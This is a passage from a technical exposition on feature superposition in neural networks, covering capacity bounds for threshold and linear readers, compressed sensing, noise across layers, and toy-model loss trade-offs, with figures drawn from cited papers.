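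The difference looks much larger when the width is fixed. At width 4096 with 50 active features, the midpoint formula allows about 28,000 features, and the optimised one allows about 310 million. The number of features enters only through its logarithm, so a moderate change in the constant changes the capacity by a large factor. Both are limiting formulas, so some errors remain at a finite size. The error formulas above predict about 0.08 errors per input at the midpoint limit and about 0.19 at the optimised one.

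The logarithm comes from requiring every reading to be right at the same time. Li and colleagues also prove that the fraction of wrong readings goes to zero whenever d/k grows without limit, whatever the total number of features. At θ = 0.5, only three readings in a million are wrong in the example, but roughly one input in four has an error, which could easily be overlooked if only average accuracy is reported.

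### A guarantee for fixed directions

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a similar result for their model of fixed directions and yes-or-no features that fire independently with probability p. The bias for feature i is

bᵢ = −½‖wᵢ‖² − p·Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ), summed over all j other than i

The first part puts the threshold halfway between the readings that an absent and an active feature would have without noise. The second part subtracts the average interference, so that a feature whose overlaps are mostly positive doesn't raise constant false alarms. Adding this bias to the reading gives

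‖wᵢ‖²·(xᵢ − ½) + Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)·(xⱼ − p)

For directions of length 1, the first term is +½ if the feature is active and −½ if it is absent. The second term averages zero. As long as it stays below ½ in size, the ReLU output is positive for active features and zero for absent ones. Doubling the output brings active features back to about 1.

The proof then needs the chance that the second term reaches ½. Bernstein's inequality bounds it. If independent terms with average zero have total variance V and none exceeds μ in size, then

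P(|sum| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−½t²/(V + μt/3))

Here μ is the largest overlap between any two directions. If the directions form a tight frame, V is at most pn/d, which equals k/d when k is the average number of active features. Setting t = ½ bounds the failure probability for one feature, and multiplying by n bounds the chance that any feature fails. For this to be at most ε, it is enough that

k ≤ d·(1/(8·ln(2n/ε)) − μ/6)

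The factor of 8 also appears in Li and colleagues' midpoint formula, because the threshold is halfway in both readers. When μ is small compared with 1/ln n, the average number of active features can be of order d/ln n. Ivanitskiy and colleagues' guarantee holds for every possible set of active features, but only up to a set size of order √d.

The theorem is better at describing how the limit scales than at predicting the limit for a particular layer. With 100,000 random directions at width 4096, the largest overlap among all five billion pairs is about 0.1. The right-hand side is then negative for any useful ε, so the theorem guarantees nothing, even though the normal approximation predicts very few errors. Bernstein's inequality allows for the possibility that every overlap is as large as the largest one. If all the overlaps were as small as the Welch bound permits, the theorem's guarantee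 would cover 99% of inputs when up to 20 features are active on average. The normal approximation with the same midpoint threshold gives a limit of about 38 active features.

A second part of the theorem covers the case where every output must be within δ of the true value. The first term in the brackets then becomes δ²/(8·ln(2n/ε)) and the second becomes δμ/6. Getting within 0.1 therefore allows at most a hundredth as many active features as only detecting whether each feature is present.

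Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with 50 features in 25 dimensions, where six features are active. The feature directions form an equiangular tight frame, in which any two directions overlap by +1/7 or −1/7. Six active features can raise the reading of an absent feature to at most 6/7, so a threshold of 6/7 rules out false alarms. An active feature reads 1 plus or minus up to 5/7, and in their example all six exceed the threshold.

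Subtracting 6/7 leaves outputs of 2/7, 4/7 or 6/7. The paper multiplies these by 7/3, which gives 2/3, 4/3 or 2 where the correct value is 1. The network identifies exactly the right features, but their values are off by a third or more. Another set of six features could also produce a miss, and for this frame only sets of up to three features are always safe.

### Graded values

When features are either 0 or 1, a threshold can be placed in the gap between the two values. If values can be anywhere between 0 and 1, as in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, there is no gap, and any threshold that blocks noise also blocks weak features. In the pentagon above, with a squared length of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447, a feature with value 1 comes out at exactly 1, but one with value 0.5 comes out at 0.28, and anything below 0.31 comes out at 0.

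The detection example also gets much worse if the 50 active features at width 4096 have values spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The noise falls from 0.11 to 0.064. A threshold of 0.35 keeps false alarms at about 0.003 per input, the same as before, but it misses every feature that reads below 0.35, which is about 17 of the 50. The threshold that minimises total errors is about 0.28, and it still leaves nearly 15 errors per input, almost all of them missed weak features.

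The harm from missing small feature values depends on the loss. Missing a feature with value 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the squared error, so a network trained to reconstruct values can tolerate many such misses. They are a bigger problem for a network that has to act on whether a feature is present, whatever its value. Ivanitskiy and colleagues restrict their theorem to values of 0 and 1 because their criterion counts missing an active feature as a failure, however small its value.

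### Smoother activations

Many language models use smoother functions in place of the ReLU. *Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) notes that GELU, Swish and sigmoid resemble the ReLU in favouring positive outputs and suppressing or excluding negative ones. They don't all suppress them to exactly zero, however. GELU is defined as

GELU(z) = z·Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z, as in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026).

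With a bias of −0.5, an absent feature with no interference gives GELU(−0.5) = −0.15, where a ReLU would give 0. A later bias can cancel this constant, but the variation around it is harder to cancel. The slope of GELU at −0.5 is 0.13, so about 13% of any small interference gets through, and noise of 0.11 becomes about 0.015 on every absent feature.

Larger weights solve most of the problem. If the network multiplies the reading and the bias by ten, an absent feature gives GELU(−5), which is about −0.000001, and an active feature gives almost exactly 5. Dividing by ten then recovers the ReLU's outputs of 0 and 0.5. Unlike a ReLU, which behaves the same way at every scale, GELU acts as a sharp threshold only when its inputs are large. Gurnee and colleagues treat the two as essentially the same when reasoning about neurons, which is reasonable for large inputs but less so near zero.

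A smooth activation lets through signal as well as noise. When Samanta and colleagues repeated their suppression experiment with GELU, the typical size of the suppressed output fell from 0.136 to 0.007, but the probability of ranking an input with the feature above one without it barely changed, from 0.853 to 0.851. With a ReLU, that probability had dropped to 0.504 because the threshold had set almost all the outputs to zero. A later layer could still have used the tiny GELU outputs by amplifying them.

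### Superposition without a ReLU

The linear model fails at superposition because the loss charges it for every spurious reading of an absent feature. A different loss can remove that charge. Suppose each input has one target feature t, and the loss is only

(x′ₜ − xₜ)²

where x′ₜ is the network's output for the target. The outputs for all other features can then take any value at no cost. Place 100 directions of length 1 around a circle, 3.6 degrees apart, and activate one feature with value 0.7. Its own reading is 0.7, so the loss is zero, with no bias and no activation function. The loss would still be zero with a thousand directions. Small linear networks trained on a loss of this kind can separate dozens of features in two dimensions, even with some weak interference from other features.

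This is superposition in the sense that a suitable decoder can recover the features, but the decoder has to do what the ReLU did before. The two neighbours of the active feature have readings of 0.6986, and nearly half of all features have positive readings. To identify the active feature, the decoder has to pick out the largest of the 100 readings, which is a nonlinear operation. This need doesn't show up in the loss because the loss specifies in advance which output to check.

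A later layer in a real network usually has no such information. It has to read each feature with no indication of which ones are present, so false readings of absent features matter. The active feature's reading also exceeds its neighbours' by only 0.0014, so a second feature at right angles to the active one, with a value of just 0.05, can raise a neighbour's reading by 0.003 and make that reading the largest.

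## What different readers can recover from the same vector

The number of features that can share a layer depends on what the reader can compute and on whether it must be right on every input with k active features or only on almost all of them. For a million features with 50 active, the width required in theory ranges from about 870,000 dimensions to about 1,000, depending on these two conditions.

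### Linear readers

A linear reader takes the inner product of h with a *reading direction* vᵢ and does nothing more. So far the reading direction has been the feature direction wᵢ itself, but a network can learn a different one. Garg and colleagues asked how wide a layer must be for some choice of both sets of directions to put every reading within ε of the true value. They required this on every input with at most k active features whose values lie between −1 and 1. A width of order k²·log n is sufficient, where "of order" allows a constant factor that depends on ε. If n is larger than 5k³/ε², a width of order

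(k²/log k)·log(n/k)

is also necessary. The two bounds differ by little more than the factor log k.

The sufficient width comes from the worst-case calculation in the first section, where the reader uses the feature directions themselves.

The necessary width is harder to prove because a reader can avoid interference between overlapping features by using its own directions. For example, the features w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8) overlap by 0.6. The reading directions v₁ = (1, −0.75) and v₂ = (0, 1.25) still recover both values exactly, because v₁ is orthogonal to w₂ and v₂ is orthogonal to w₁. The interference from feature j in reading i depends on vᵢ·wⱼ, not on wᵢ·wⱼ.

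Garg and colleagues take this to an extreme. Suppose c₁, …, cₙ, a and b are nearly orthogonal unit vectors, each feature direction is wᵢ = cᵢ + 3a, and each reading direction is vᵢ = cᵢ + 3b. Any two feature directions then point almost the same way, with a cosine of about 0.9, and so do any two reading directions. Each feature's reading direction is about 84 degrees from its feature direction. Yet vᵢ·wᵢ is close to 1, and vᵢ·wⱼ is close to 0 for j ≠ i. Proving that crowded feature directions must overlap would therefore not show how well such a layer can be read. This construction needs long vectors, here of length about 3.2. If all the feature and reading vectors have length close to 1 and the readings are accurate, each reading direction must nearly coincide with its feature direction.

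The proof instead uses the n × n matrix VᵀW, which contains every inner product vᵢ·wⱼ. Its diagonal entries must be near 1, and its rank is at most d.

1. A theorem published by Noga Alon in 2003 says that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and all other entries below ξ in size has a rank of at least order ln n/(ξ²·ln(1/ξ)). With ξ = ε/k, the layer is too narrow for this, so some feature must interfere with another's reading by more than ε/k.
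2. One such pair does no harm, since ε/k is far below the tolerance. But the theorem applies just as well to any large subset of the features, so every group of n/(4k+1) features contains an interfering pair.
3. Draw a line between the features of each interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, says that there must be many lines if every group of this size contains one. There are enough for some reading to have 2k features that each disturb it by more than ε/k.
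4. At least k of those 2k disturbances have the same sign. An input that activates exactly those k features pushes the reading off by more than ε.

Separate reading directions do not lower the minimum average interference either. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) show that for any linear reader with vᵢ·wᵢ = 1 for every feature, the average of (vᵢ·wⱼ)² over pairs of different features is at least the Welch bound, (n−d)/(d(n−1)). For a fixed set of feature directions, the best reader of feature i picks up total squared interference of 1/hᵢ − 1, where hᵢ is the feature's share of the width. Random directions share the width almost equally, and in seven tests they came within 0.05% of the bound.

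Having average interference at the floor does not guarantee that any feature is readable. If a layer stores 2d features by assigning two to each of d orthogonal directions, its average interference is exactly at the floor, but no reader can tell apart the two features that share a direction.

### Sparse optimisation

A linear reader treats interference as noise, although it is not random. Given the value of an active feature, a reader can calculate exactly what that feature adds to every other reading. *Compressed sensing*, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, uses this fact. Its best-known method, basis pursuit, picks the list of feature values x′ with the smallest total size Σ|x′ⱼ| among all lists that would produce the observed vector (Wx′ = h).

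With suitable directions and a width of order k·log(n/k), basis pursuit can exactly recover every input with at most k active features. Garg and colleagues trace this result to 2006 papers by Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the width basis pursuit needs but nearly quadruples the width a linear reader needs.

The circle of 100 directions from the previous section shows why the smallest total gives the right answer. The readings barely distinguished the active feature, with value 0.7, from its neighbours. But if values cannot be negative, any other combination of directions that reaches the same point follows a longer path, so its values add up to more than 0.7.

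One layer of threshold readers cannot carry out such a search, because it computes all its outputs at once and each output depends on a single inner product. Suppose feature A is active at 1, feature B is active at 0.2 and feature C is absent. A overlaps with B by 0.3 and with C by 0.6, and B and C are orthogonal. The readings are 1.06 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.6 for C. If the readers share a threshold, any value that lets B through also lets C through.

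The strongest reading is 1.06, for A. Subtracting 1.06 times A's direction from the vector gives new readings of 0.18 for B and −0.04 for C, so B now stands out and C is close to zero. This is one step of matching pursuit. It needs a first round of readings, a choice of what to subtract based on them, and a second round on the corrected vector.

*High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) describes several other practical algorithms that also work in rounds, repeatedly comparing their current estimate with the observed vector and correcting the difference. A deep network could use several layers for such rounds, and Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement algorithms of this type. The proof does not establish whether trained language models do so. Each round also works with n estimates, far more than the number of neurons in a layer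 if n is in the millions.

Vompa argues that the encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder has the limits of a linear reader because it makes only one pass. If so, a language model could hold features packed too densely for the autoencoder to find. The argument shows that this is possible but doesn't measure how many such features exist.

### Every input or almost every input

Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a threshold hardly helps. Suppose each feature is either absent or present with value 1, and each reader may choose its own direction and threshold. If the readers have to be right on every input with at most k active features, and k is below √n, the necessary width is still of order (k²/log k)·log(n/k). A ReLU or any other increasing activation makes no difference, because it can't reverse the ranking of any two readings. Yet the threshold readers in the previous section worked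 for k of order d/log n, so a width of order k·log n was enough.

Both results concern the same kind of reader but different inputs. The proof above constructs an input whose k active features all disturb the same reading in the same direction, which almost never happens with random inputs.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact test for the strict demand when the reader uses the feature directions. The input that most resembles feature i without containing it activates the k features with the largest positive overlaps with wᵢ. The input that hides feature i best activates the feature itself and the k − 1 others with the most negative overlaps. One threshold can handle both inputs only if

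(sum of the k largest positive overlaps) + (sum of the k − 1 largest negative overlaps, signs dropped) < ‖wᵢ‖²

If this holds for every feature, the readers can be given biases that make them correct on every input with up to k active features. Anyone who knows the directions can check this condition by sorting the overlaps, whereas the corresponding condition for basis pursuit is hard to check.

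For the 50 features in 25 dimensions whose overlaps are all +1/7 or −1/7, the left side is (2k−1)/7. This is below 1 only up to k = 3, so only sets of up to three features were always safe in that example. For equiangular tight frames with many more features than dimensions, the limit is about ½√d, or 32 active features at width 4096. For Gaussian directions, Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that the limit is at least of order √(d/log n) and at most of order √d.

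The strict demand allows few active features at realistic sizes. With 100,000 random directions at width 4096, the largest overlaps of a typical feature average about 0.063 in size, and the test fails at nine active features. By comparison, the threshold readers in the previous section handled 50 random active features in the same layer on at least 99% of inputs.

Vompa's bounds show the same gap without any threshold. Fix a set of k active features, draw the feature directions at random and use plain linear readers. With no other noise in the vector, all n readings are within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ if

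d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2n/δ)

A single reading is off by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−dε²/2k), and multiplying this bound by n covers all the readings. The resulting width grows as k·log n, whereas Garg and colleagues showed that a linear reader needs nearly k²·log n. The reader is linear in both cases, so a change of reader cannot explain the difference.

The difference comes from the order of the choices. Vompa's guarantee covers any set of active features chosen before the directions are drawn, but those directions will fail on some other sets. There are about 10¹⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 features out of 100,000, so a failure rate of 1% allows for 10¹⁸³ bad sets. To rule them all out by the same argument, δ has to be smaller than one divided by the number of sets. The logarithm in the formula then grows to roughly k·ln(n/k), and the width becomes quadratic in k again.

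The table compares the resulting widths for a million features. The first row gives a sufficient width. The other two give limiting formulas for random directions and random active sets. Li and colleagues cite the last formula from work on compressed sensing with nonnegative values.

| Reader and demand | Width | k = 5 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, error below ε = ½ on every input | 6k²·ln(2n)/ε² | 8,700 | 870,000 |
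| Best threshold, no error on almost every input | k(√(2·ln k) + √(2·ln(n−k)))² | 250 | 3,200 |
| Sparse optimisation, exact on almost every input | 2k·ln(n/k) | 120 | 990 |

With 50 active features, the width in the first row is just below a million, the width at which all the features could be orthogonal.

Training lowers the average loss over the data, so it does little to protect combinations of features that never occur. The looser demand therefore usually better describes what a network has to achieve. It is too optimistic if the data often activates together features that interfere with the same reading, or if someone searches for inputs that do so.

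### The limit for a particular set of directions

Garg and colleagues' bounds apply to the best possible directions, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues' test assumes that readers use the feature directions. Borobia and colleagues calculate the strict limit for any given set of directions with the best possible threshold reader. For feature i, one group of vectors comes from all inputs that contain the feature and the other from all inputs that lack it, with at most k active features in each input. The inner product with a weighted average of vectors is the weighted average of their inner products, so a threshold that separates the two groups also separates their weighted averages. Such a threshold exists exactly when no weighted average of vectors from one group equals a weighted average from the other.

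Solving a single linear programme gives the largest k for which this holds. For the three directions at 120°, the largest k is two, since all three features together give the same vector as none. Borobia and colleagues also prove that, for any set of more than d + 1 directions, the largest k that works for all features is at most about d/2. This bound matters mainly when n is only slightly larger than d, because the bound of Garg and colleagues is much stricter for large n.

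They calculated the limit for the worst feature in small networks with twice as many features as dimensions. In networks trained with a loss that penalises the fourth power of each error, the guaranteed limit was four active features at width 50 and ten at width 400. With random directions, the limits were three and eight. The limit grew by a factor of about two and a half as width increased eightfold, which is close to the square-root growth that the worst-case theory predicts. The benefit of training had stopped growing by width 400.

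With a squared-error loss, the worst feature became unreadable as soon as a second feature was active. Training had left some feature directions much shorter than others, and a combination of longer ones could be mistaken for a short one. The strict limit describes one feature on its worst input, so a network can do badly by this measure and still have a low average loss.

Borobia and colleagues then examined 40 published matrices from language models, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from a model's own layers. In every matrix, some feature was certain to fail with 4 to 40 fewer active features than in a random matrix of the same shape. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised model had almost the same average interference as random directions, so the unevenness seems to come from what the model learned, though this comparison is based on one pair of models.

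### Readers that test for combinations

A later layer usually has to combine features. A neuron might detect "in French and mentions a dog" by adding the readings of both features and comparing the sum with a threshold. Without noise, the sum is 0 if neither feature is active, 1 if one is and 2 if both are. The natural threshold is 1.5, which leaves a margin of 0.5 on either side.

A reader of one feature and a reader of the sum of two both have a margin of ½, but the sum contains the noise of both readings, so its typical noise is √(2k/d) instead of √(k/d). At width 4096 with 50 active features, this raises the typical noise from 0.11 to 0.16. The margin is then 3.2 times the typical noise instead of 4.5 times, so errors happen about seven times in ten thousand instead of three times in a million.

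Testing pairs also creates many more chances for an error. Among 100,000 features with 50 active, about five million pairs have exactly one active member. At a threshold of 3/2, more than 3,000 of them would give a false alarm on each input. Pairs with no active member are far more numerous, but interference would have to raise their sums by 1.5, which practically never happens.

Li and colleagues calculated the width needed to test every pair when the directions are random Gaussian vectors and each pair has one threshold unit. The required width depends on the threshold and on whether success means that the expected number of errors per input goes to zero or that almost every input has no errors. The table gives the limits when ln k is small compared with ln n, then the values from the full formulas for one case.

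| Threshold | Criterion | Limiting width | n = 100,000, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | Expected errors go to zero | 16k·ln n | 12,300 |
| 3/2 | No error on almost every input | 8k·ln n | 11,500 |
| Best | Expected errors go to zero | 4k·ln n | 9,000 |
| Best | No error on almost every input | 2k·ln n | 8,700 |

The factor of 16 comes from counting pairs. A pair with one active member gives a false alarm with probability about exp(−d/16k), and there are about kn such pairs. The expected number of false alarms therefore goes to zero when d exceeds 16k·ln(kn), which is close to 16k·ln n if k is much smaller than n.

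The factor of 8 comes from the worst pair on an input. All the sums reuse the same n readings, so the worst pair with one active member combines the largest active reading with the largest inactive one. The noise in these readings is about √(2·ln k)·√(k/d) and √(2·ln n)·√(k/d), respectively. If ln k is small, only the noise in the inactive reading matters, and keeping it below ½ requires a width of 8k·ln n.

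The criteria differ because errors tend to occur together. If one active feature has an unusually high reading, all of its pairs with inactive features move closer to a false alarm. A rare input can then produce enough errors to raise the average, even though almost every other input has none. In one simulation by Li and colleagues, with 1,024 active features out of 1024⁶⁴, none of the 4,096 sampled inputs had errors, but the expected number of errors per input was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹.

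Choosing a better threshold reduces the required width by a factor of four under either criterion, for the same reason as with single features. When ln k is small, the threshold can move from 3/2 almost up to 2, which raises the margin against false alarms from ½ to nearly 1. Doubling the margin allows twice the noise, and the noise doubles when the width is cut to a quarter.

In the numerical example, the widest and narrowest layers differ by a factor of 1.4 and not 8. With 50 active features out of 100,000, ln k is 3.9 and ln n is 11.5, so the noise on active features still matters. The full formula for the last row is

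k·(3√(2·ln k) + √(2·ln(n−k)))²

A false alarm involves one active and one inactive reading, and a miss involves two active readings, so the active noise counts three times. In the opposite limit, where ln k is almost as large as ln n, all four widths equal 32k·ln k.

Reading the features individually requires a width of only about 2,900 in the same example. A network could therefore recover the features with thresholds in one layer and combine the clean results in the next, using a third of the width needed for direct testing. It would need an extra layer with a separate unit for every feature. Li and colleagues find that the ratio between the two widths ranges from 1 to 4, depending on k and n. For inputs chosen by an adversary, testing pairs again requires a width of order k²·log n.

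### Noise carried from layer to layer

A layer that passes on noisy results adds to the noise in the next layer. If the noise from the previous layer is independent of the new interference, their variances add. Suppose a reading at width 4096 has interference of typical size 0.11 and receives the same amount of noise from the layer before. The total noise then has a typical size of 0.16, and at a threshold of ½ the expected number of false alarms among 100,000 features rises from 0.3 to about 69 per input.

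Even if some threshold separates active from absent features, the gap may be too small for the next layer to use. Borobia and colleagues measure the gap as the shortest distance between the two sets of weighted averages described above. For each feature, the best reader stays correct under any disturbance of the vector shorter than half that distance, but this tolerance doesn't remove noise already in the vector.

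Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, construct networks in which layers that compute alternate with layers that remove noise. With n yes-or-no features, a single neuron can compute whether two are both active as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but using one neuron per pair would take about n²/2 neurons. Instead, each neuron takes input from a random subset of features and activates when at least two of them are active. Each pair falls in several neurons' subsets, and averaging those neurons' outputs gives the answer for that pair plus a small error from other active features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a width of order √n is enough to read out every pair, even when the input features are in superposition.

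If the next layer computes with these slightly wrong answers, the error can grow exponentially with depth. The correcting layer prevents this by rounding:

1. It gives each feature a new direction with the value +1 or −1 on about √(d/k) randomly chosen neurons and 0 on all the others.
2. It reads every feature from the noisy vector and adds each reading, with the appropriate sign, to that feature's neurons. Without noise, every neuron would hold a whole number.
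3. It rounds every neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, using a staircase function built from ReLUs. One step of the staircase is 3·ReLU(x − ⅓) − 3·ReLU(x − ⅔), which turns 0.2 into 0 and 0.9 into 1.

Rounding removes any error below one third, and the only remaining noise is the interference between the new directions. The layer makes a mistake if three or more active features collide on one neuron, which is rare when k is small, or if the noise on a neuron exceeds one third.

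The noise condition limits the number of features. Each neuron collects readings from about n/√(kd) features. The errors in these readings have random signs and typical size √(k/d), so the total error grows as the square root of the number of readings. For a fixed k, the total stays small as long as n is below order d^1.5. Hänni and colleagues alternate the two kinds of layer to obtain a network of width about n^(2/3)·k², again ignoring logarithms, that can carry out a computation of any polynomial depth. The network needs two layers per step and works on all but a negligible share of sparse inputs.

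The result describes growth rates, and the constants matter at practical sizes. At width 4096, d^1.5 is about 262,000, but with four active features and random directions, the typical error on a neuron reaches one third at about 15,000 features. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments in which small changes to the activations of the smallest version of GPT-2 hardly affected its output, and they call this weak evidence for error correction in real networks.

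*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives an upper limit on how many new features a layer can compute, whatever method it uses. The argument uses tasks in which each output indicates whether a specified pair of inputs is active. The network's parameters have to encode which pairs the task specifies, and for m outputs this takes at least order m·log m bits. A layer with d × d weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight therefore needs a width of at least order √(m·log m), so a layer of width d can compute at most order d²/log d features.

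For example, 100,000 features form about five billion pairs, so specifying one pair takes about 32 bits. A 4096 × 4096 matrix with 8 bits per weight contains 134 million bits, enough to specify about four million pairs. The number of weights therefore limits how many features a network can compute, even without any interference. The number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the width, so for large widths this limit is much lower than the limit on storing features.

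The networks of Hänni and colleagues make about n²/2 answers readable at a width near √n without breaking this limit. They always compute every pair, so their parameters don't have to record which pairs to compute. A later layer that uses particular pairs has to store that choice in its own weights.

Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to the limit, with a width of order √m·log m. When no input feature takes part in too many outputs, the construction assigns each output its own random set of neurons. Each output's two input features send their signals to that set, and a bias of −1 with a ReLU leaves a positive value only if both are active. Overlaps between sets leave faint noise on other neurons. The network averages over each output's set, writes the result in a new random code and applies a threshold, which removes the noise and makes the result exact. Since no noise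 passes to the next step, the network can be as deep as necessary.

This construction assumes that only a small, fixed number of inputs are active. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the width by a factor of order k·2ᵏ·log n, which makes the construction impractical for 50 active features. The width of Hänni and colleagues' network grows faster with n but only quadratically with k.

Trained networks offer limited evidence about either construction. According to Adler and Shavit, later work found that small networks trained by gradient descent also route paired inputs to a shared set of neurons. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained a network on the all-pairs task but did not approach the theoretical limits, because it restricted the number of neurons but allowed many parameters.

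Computing more features also makes the next vector harder to read. If 50 features are active, they form 1,225 pairs, and writing a result for every pair into a layer of width 4096 would raise the typical noise from 0.11 to 0.55. As Li and colleagues note, a later layer has to store the outputs it reads, so a network that computes combinations can write only some of them to the next layer.

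## When one more direction lowers the loss

A network that drops a feature can still output its average value, and the average squared error is then the feature's variance, which is p(1 − p) for a yes-or-no feature with firing probability p. Representing the feature removes this error. But once the directions overlap, some error remains in the feature's own reading, and the readings of other features get worse. One more direction lowers the loss exactly when

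I × (variance of the new feature) > I × (error left in its own reading) + (increase in the weighted error of all other readings)

The left side is the feature benefit, and the right side is the loss added by interference. Both errors on the right are measured after the network has adjusted its directions and biases to make room for the added direction.

### A linear network gains nothing beyond d features

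Without the ReLU, the toy model's output is x′ = WᵀWx + b. The bias can correct for average values, so only deviations from the average matter. If the features are independent and have the same variance, the loss is proportional to

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wⱼ·wᵢ)²

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features. Elhage and colleagues adapted this formula from earlier work by Saxe and others on how linear networks learn. The first sum is the benefit term. A feature whose direction has length zero contributes Iᵢ to it, and a feature whose direction has length 1 contributes nothing. The second sum is the interference term.

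Both sums are multiplied by the variance, which is p(1 − p) for yes-or-no features. A single active feature is enough to cause false readings of absent ones, so as features become rarer, interference falls only as fast as the benefit does. Sparsity therefore doesn't affect which arrangement is best for a linear network.

Two equally important features in one dimension show the trade. Let s and t be the squared lengths of their directions. The squared overlap is then st, and the two sums come to

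(1 − s)² + (1 − t)² + 2st = 1 + (1 − s − t)²

The lowest possible loss is 1. The network reaches it by giving feature 1 full length and dropping feature 2, by giving each a squared length of ½, or by any split in between. Giving both features full length gives a loss of 2, the same as storing nothing.

The same holds for any n and d. With equal importance, the two sums together equal the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I, which is Σ(1 − λᵢ)², where the λᵢ are the n eigenvalues of WᵀW. At most d eigenvalues are nonzero, and each zero eigenvalue contributes 1, so the loss is at least n − d. Storing d features orthogonally and dropping the rest achieves this bound. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) gives essentially this proof. If importances differ, the minimum loss is the sum of the n − d smallest importances, by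 the Eckart–Young theorem, a standard result on approximating a matrix by one of lower rank. The network reaches this minimum by keeping the d most important features.

Separate reading directions greatly lower the loss in a layer that is already crowded, but they don't lower this minimum. Shi and colleagues compare the two kinds of linear reader on a tight frame of unit-length directions. Reading along the feature directions gives a loss of n(n−d)/d, and the best separate reading directions give n − d. For 100,000 features at width 4096, the losses are about 2.3 million and 95,904, in units of one feature's variance. Storing nothing would give a loss of 100,000.

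This result assumes that the features vary independently and that the loss penalizes false readings. Prieto and colleagues show that a linear network can exactly cancel the interference on absent features if the n features vary together in at most d independent ways. The single-target loss discussed earlier does not penalize false readings. In *alternative models of superposition*, Roe and Goldstein (2025) used that loss to train a linear network on 100 features in two dimensions, and the network correctly identified 31 of them when tested one at a time.

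### Inputs with one active feature

With a ReLU, the number of features active together changes the kind of error. Elhage and colleagues therefore split the loss by that number:

L = (1−p)ⁿL₀ + p(1−p)ⁿ⁻¹L₁ + p²(1−p)ⁿ⁻²L₂ + …

Here Lₖ adds up the average loss over every possible choice of k active features. L₀ is the loss on an empty input, and it only penalises positive biases. When an active feature has the value 1, the next term is

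L₁ = Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)²

This has the same two parts as the linear loss, except that an overlap now adds to the loss only if it exceeds −bⱼ. Active features interfere with one another's readings only in L₂ and later terms, whose weights contain p² or higher powers of p.

With five features that each fire on 5% of inputs, 77% of inputs are empty, 20% have one active feature and about 2% have more, so L₁ largely determines the outcome. Whether L₁ dominates depends on the average number of active features, np, and not just on how rare each feature is. If 10,000 features each fire on one input in 200, an average of 50 are active and practically no input has just one. The expansion remains useful in such a layer if each feature overlaps with only a few others, because only activity within that small group causes errors. Elhage and colleagues found that their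 trained networks often arranged features this way.

If all the represented features have length 1, equal importance and zero bias, the benefit part of L₁ is constant, so minimising the loss means choosing points on a sphere to minimise the sum of ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)² over all pairs. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem of finding how mutually repelling electrons settle on a sphere. Electrons repel at every distance, but two feature directions stop affecting each other once they are at least 90 degrees apart. Using both directions along each of d perpendicular axes therefore gives 2d feature directions with no interference in L₁.

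In two dimensions, at most four features fit without interference. Dropping a fifth adds 1 to L₁. Arranging all five as a pentagon with zero bias instead creates ten false readings of 0.31, whose squares add up to 0.95, so including the fifth feature lowers the loss by only about 0.05. As described earlier, a negative bias with longer directions removes the false readings but cuts off weak features when values are graded.

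Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, derived an exact formula for this case, in which one feature is active at a time with a value uniform between 0 and 1. For six features in two dimensions, it gives the following losses when the network predicts the mean for dropped features:

| Features kept | Error from dropped features | Error from kept features | Total loss |
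|---|---|---|---|
| 4, as a square | 0.097 | 0 | 0.097 |
| 5, as a pentagon | 0.049 | 0.013 | 0.062 |
| 6, as a hexagon | 0 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

Each added feature brings the same benefit, 0.049. The fifth adds 0.013 in interference and clipping, and the sixth adds 0.035. Both lower the loss overall, but the net gain falls from 0.035 for the fifth to 0.014 for the sixth, even though no two features are ever active together.

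### Two yes-or-no features in one dimension

The smallest case with a real decision has two independent features and one dimension. Each feature has value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network can give the dimension to feature 1 and output the mean, p, for feature 2. Or it can store them in opposite directions, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, with zero bias. These are the squared errors, weighted by importance:

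| Active features | Probability | Drop feature 2 | Opposite directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | I₂p² | 0 |
| Only feature 1 | p(1 − p) | I₂p² | 0 |
| Only feature 2 | p(1 − p) | I₂(1 − p)² | 0 |
| Both | p² | I₂(1 − p)² | I₁ + I₂ |

When both features fire, their directions cancel and the network outputs zero for each. Weighting the errors by their probabilities gives

dropping feature 2: I₂p(1 − p)

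opposite directions: (I₁ + I₂)p²

If feature 2 is no more important than feature 1, it is the right one to drop, and sharing wins when

p < I₂/(I₁ + 2I₂)

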